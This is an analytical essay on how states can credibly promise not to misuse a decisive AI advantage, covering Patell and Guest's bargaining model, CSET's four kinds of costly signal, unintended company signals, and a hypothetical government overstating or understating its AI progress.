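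When the penalty is large enough, both types of state make the promise and keep it, so the rival is safe without learning which type it faces. The rival can use the promise to tell them apart only if an aggressive state would rather fight early than hold the advantage and never use it. An aggressive state might prefer to fight early if it feared that its rivals would catch up.

In Sartori's model, a state always faces another dispute in which it needs to be believed. A state with a decisive advantage may no longer need to be. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. They still think breaking the promise would have some downside, because a country might prefer prospering peacefully to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

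How a state behaves today is a poor guide to how it will behave once it is far more powerful, and a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem.

The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. New leaders may take office, or current leaders may grow more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. Suppose a rival would lose 1 unit of value in a preventive war and 10 if it were trampled. The rival will attack if it believes there is more than a one-in-ten chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive and trample it.

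Patell and Guest apply this calculation to a promise that already carries a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive state. That seems mistaken, because the same penalty would restrain a state that turned aggressive later. The problem arises when the penalty is smaller, or when new leaders value dominance more than their predecessors did.

Government policy on AI can change quickly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts how the Trump administration barred non-Americans from two Anthropic models on 12 June, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. A foreign government that relied on the June policy would soon have been wrong, although nobody had lied to it. But the decision concerned access to AI, so it provides little evidence about whether American leaders would come to want dominance.

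### Why uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest reply that real rivals are unlikely to be so certain of the danger. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against others.

With the same costs as before, the rival attacks if it puts the overall chance of trampling above 10%. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of misuse is below 10%. Suppose instead that the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States will get it. The chance of misuse then only has to be below 28%, so a modest reassurance could be enough. A rival that expects to catch up also needs to trust the promise only until it does.

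One inference is that boasting about AI makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. A government that announces a commanding lead removes doubt about its strength that might have kept its rival calm. Understating its progress preserves that doubt, at least until the rival learns the truth.

Trying to reassure others can also reveal a state's strength. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of secret American weapons programmes that use AI, but they warn that others could take new rules as a sign that such weapons are on the way.

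### Four kinds of costly signal

A state that can't rely on its word can use costly signals to be believed. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, apply four kinds of costly signal to AI. The four kinds come from Quek, who sorted signals by when a state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later.

| Signal | When the state pays | AI example | Can it show strength? | Can it show harmlessness? |
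|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | Yes, if it promises a demonstration by a set date | Only if the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking its word |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large test facilities | A little, by showing resources | Not against a state expecting dominance |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Accounting for the AI chips in data centres | Yes, by showing computing power | Not through the cost, but the records may help |
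| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost | More interpretable AI models | A little, by showing technical skill | Yes, if good conduct recovers a large enough cost |

The examples are CSET's. The judgments about strength are inferences, while those about harmlessness mostly follow Patell and Guest.

In Patell and Guest's model, sunk costs do not show that a state is harmless. Both types of state want to avoid an attack, and the aggressive type gains more from avoiding one, so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Chip accounting might still reassure a rival, because the records would make a large secret project harder to hide. Depending on what they contained, the records could show strength and harmlessness at once.

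Reducible costs look more promising, although interpretable models are a weak example because their owner benefits from understanding them whether or not its aims are peaceful. Patell and Guest suggest placing something valuable in escrow instead. The United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest also mention depositing historical artefacts, which powerful AI would not make more plentiful. But the deposit would have to be worth more than dominance, and a state with a decisive advantage might take it back by force.

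Quek's finding that even low reducible costs add credibility may not apply to promises of restraint in AI, because the 1,707 American adults in those experiments judged threats to go to war. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage regards the problem of showing that AI development is not threatening as unsolved, and expects more corner-cutting if nobody gives it priority.

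### Signals that companies send by accident

CSET warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may weigh the costs of a signal differently from governments or from companies in other countries. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it published a detailed account of the model's risks. This did little to convince people of its commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had made a much bigger impression. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key research preview, but competitors rushed to respond, and Google created a fast track through its internal reviews.

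Restraint can also look like weakness. Anthropic delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product, and gave up possible revenue to avoid setting off a rush. An outsider who did not know Claude existed would have thought Anthropic had nothing to sell.

Foreign governments may take a company's signals about AI as evidence about its whole country. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. A boast meant for investors could therefore alarm a rival government, even if no official made the claim or staked the state's reputation on it. CSET thinks that consistent messages from governments and companies can make commitments more credible, but officials may still misread the messages if they don't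 understand the technology.

### A year behind or a year ahead

Suppose a government says that its country's best unreleased AI system is a year behind its rival's public models, and later says that the system is a year ahead. Both times, the system is actually level with those models. The answers about this hypothetical case are inferences, except where Patell and Guest's work on verification applies.

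A country's released models limit how weak it can claim to be. If its government says it is a year behind but one of those models is only three months behind, anyone who tests the model can see that the claim is false. To look a year behind, the country has to hold back every better model, and its companies lose sales. A company that wants customers may contradict the government.

If the companies cooperate, only insiders and foreign spies can check the claim. An inspector would have to establish that no better system existed anywhere. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres. The lie could therefore last for years, until somebody leaked the truth or the state used the system. The rival would then distrust the state's assurances and might try to sabotage the programme. But it would also have learned that the state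 was stronger than it had thought, which could help the state bargain. If the state had gained a decisive lead by then, getting caught would do it very little harm.

A claim to be a year ahead is easier to challenge. A system that good should be able to do something that no public model can, so a rival could set it a hard problem whose answer anyone can check. The government making the claim could respond within weeks without releasing the system or explaining how it works. A refusal would be suspicious but wouldn't prove the claim false, since a state that really was ahead might want to keep its abilities secret.

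The claim also has a rough deadline, because the rival's public models will reach the claimed level in about a year if progress continues at the same pace. If the government has still shown nothing as good by then, people will have reason to think it was bluffing. The state would lose credibility and look weak, and allies that had chosen its AI would have reason to reconsider. A concern for honesty should therefore restrain this claim more than the claim to be behind, provided that the government says what its system can do, since a government that says only that it is "ahead" can always point to some test on which it leads.

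If the government made both statements within a few months, its rival would know without any inspection that one was false, because only an extraordinary leap could have gained the government's system two years on the rival's in that time. A rival that couldn't tell which statement was false might well prepare for the stronger system, because underestimating it could be much more dangerous than overestimating it.
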